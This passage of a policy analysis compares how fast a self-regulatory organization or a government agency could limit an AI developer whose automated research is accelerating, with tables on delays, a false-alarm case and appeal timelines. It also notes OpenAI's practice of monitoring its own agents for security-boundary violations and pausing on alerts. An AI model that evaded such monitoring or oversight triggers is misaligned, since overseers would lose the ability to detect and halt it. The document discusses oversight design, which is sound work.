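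| The new rule takes five weeks, like the 2010 trading pauses | SRO that must write the rule | 453 → 67 | 13.7 → 1.5 times |
| The body writes the rule in 77 days, like the grid security standard | SRO that must write the rule | 453 → 290 | 13.7 → 5.3 times |
| No evaluators work inside the company, so verification takes 77 days | SRO with a trigger in force | 35 → 98 | 1.2 → 1.8 times |
| The developer reviews its own research speed every month | Voluntary body | 170 → 131 | 2.7 → 2.1 times |
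| An employee warns the agency on day 5 | Agency with emergency power | 80 → 6 | 1.6 → 1.04 times |
| The agency receives monthly reports and has embedded evaluators, and verifies first | Agency with emergency power | 80 → 33 | 1.6 → 1.2 times |

Having the rule in advance saves the SRO 418 days, more than all the other stages take together in any column. The five-week rule comes close to the same result, but a first rule on automated research would probably be harder to write than a narrow trading pause.

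The speed of a response also depends on access to evidence. An SRO with a trigger but no evaluators in place would take longer than an agency that acted on the developer's unverified data. With monthly reports and embedded evaluators, a government agency would be about as fast as the SRO. The SRO's advantage in this example therefore comes from its access to the company, which Congress could also give to an agency. The case for an SRO depends on whether it could hire better evaluators and apply its rules more consistently than an agency.

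If the SRO's duty officer made the final decision in an hour instead of a day, the delay would fall only from 35 days to 34. A developer could also act on its own data before any regulator did, as the 11-day pause in September shows. It could respond on about day 15 if it reviewed its records every month, but it would have to accept that its rivals might continue.

None of these responses would stop progress entirely. Under the sample trigger, for example, task length would keep growing while the limit applied.

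### A false alarm

Suppose the developer's research has not become faster. In the spring, its engineers changed the software that records experiments, and the software now counts each experiment twice. The monthly figures show the number of experiments doubling, and the company's managers believe them because researchers also say they feel more productive.

At an SRO with a trigger, embedded evaluators compare the figures with the company's computing bills and find no increase in experiments that used computing power. They report the error around day 32, before any limit begins. The company loses some staff time.

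An agency that acts first would impose a limit on day 80. If it corrected the mistake as fast as the government resolved the Fable 5 dispute, the unnecessary limit would last 18 days. The correction could take longer, because research records are harder to check than a hacking demonstration that any security expert can repeat. After one such error, developers would have more reason to keep ambiguous data to themselves.

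A short verification protects against this with little delay. At the four-month doubling rate, task length grows by about 8% in 14 days, compared with 56% in 77 days. Two weeks of checking is therefore easy to justify before imposing a burdensome limit, but an eleven-week investigation requires a temporary measure while it runs.

OpenAI uses a stricter rule for its own agents. When its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule suits a brief pause in one activity, but not a halt to a company's research. Monitoring also uses computing power even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI puts the amount at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors.

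### A developer that contests the finding

Now suppose the doubling is real, but the developer and the evaluators disagree about how much of it AI caused. The developer says that AI accounts for less than half of the gain, and attributes the rest to hiring 200 researchers and buying faster chips.

When the government issued its order in June, Anthropic complied the same evening and contested the order in public. It had no tribunal that could hear its case within days, so it negotiated with the officials who had issued the order. It also argued that government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

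Thomas describes how such a process could work in an SRO. The staff and the developer would first try to settle, and the SRO would hold formal hearings only for the rare disputes they could not resolve. The developer could then appeal to the SRO's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. How much these appeals add to the delay depends on whether the limit applies while they are pending.

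| When the limit begins | Delay in days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Once an official confirms it | 35 | 1.2 times |
| After a review panel's ten-day decision | 45 | 1.3 times |
| After the panel's decision and a 60-day agency review | 105 | 1.8 times |

If the limit also had to wait for the courts, the developer would have good reason to appeal even if it expected to lose, because an appeal could delay the limit for years. Elliott's case against the London Metal Exchange took almost three years, and after that long the data behind the finding would be useless.

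Waiting ten days for the panel would do little harm, and a statute could allow it if Congress worried about mistakes. After that, the limit should apply while the appeal continues. An agency official would already have confirmed the limit, which reduces the legal risk raised by *Alpine*.
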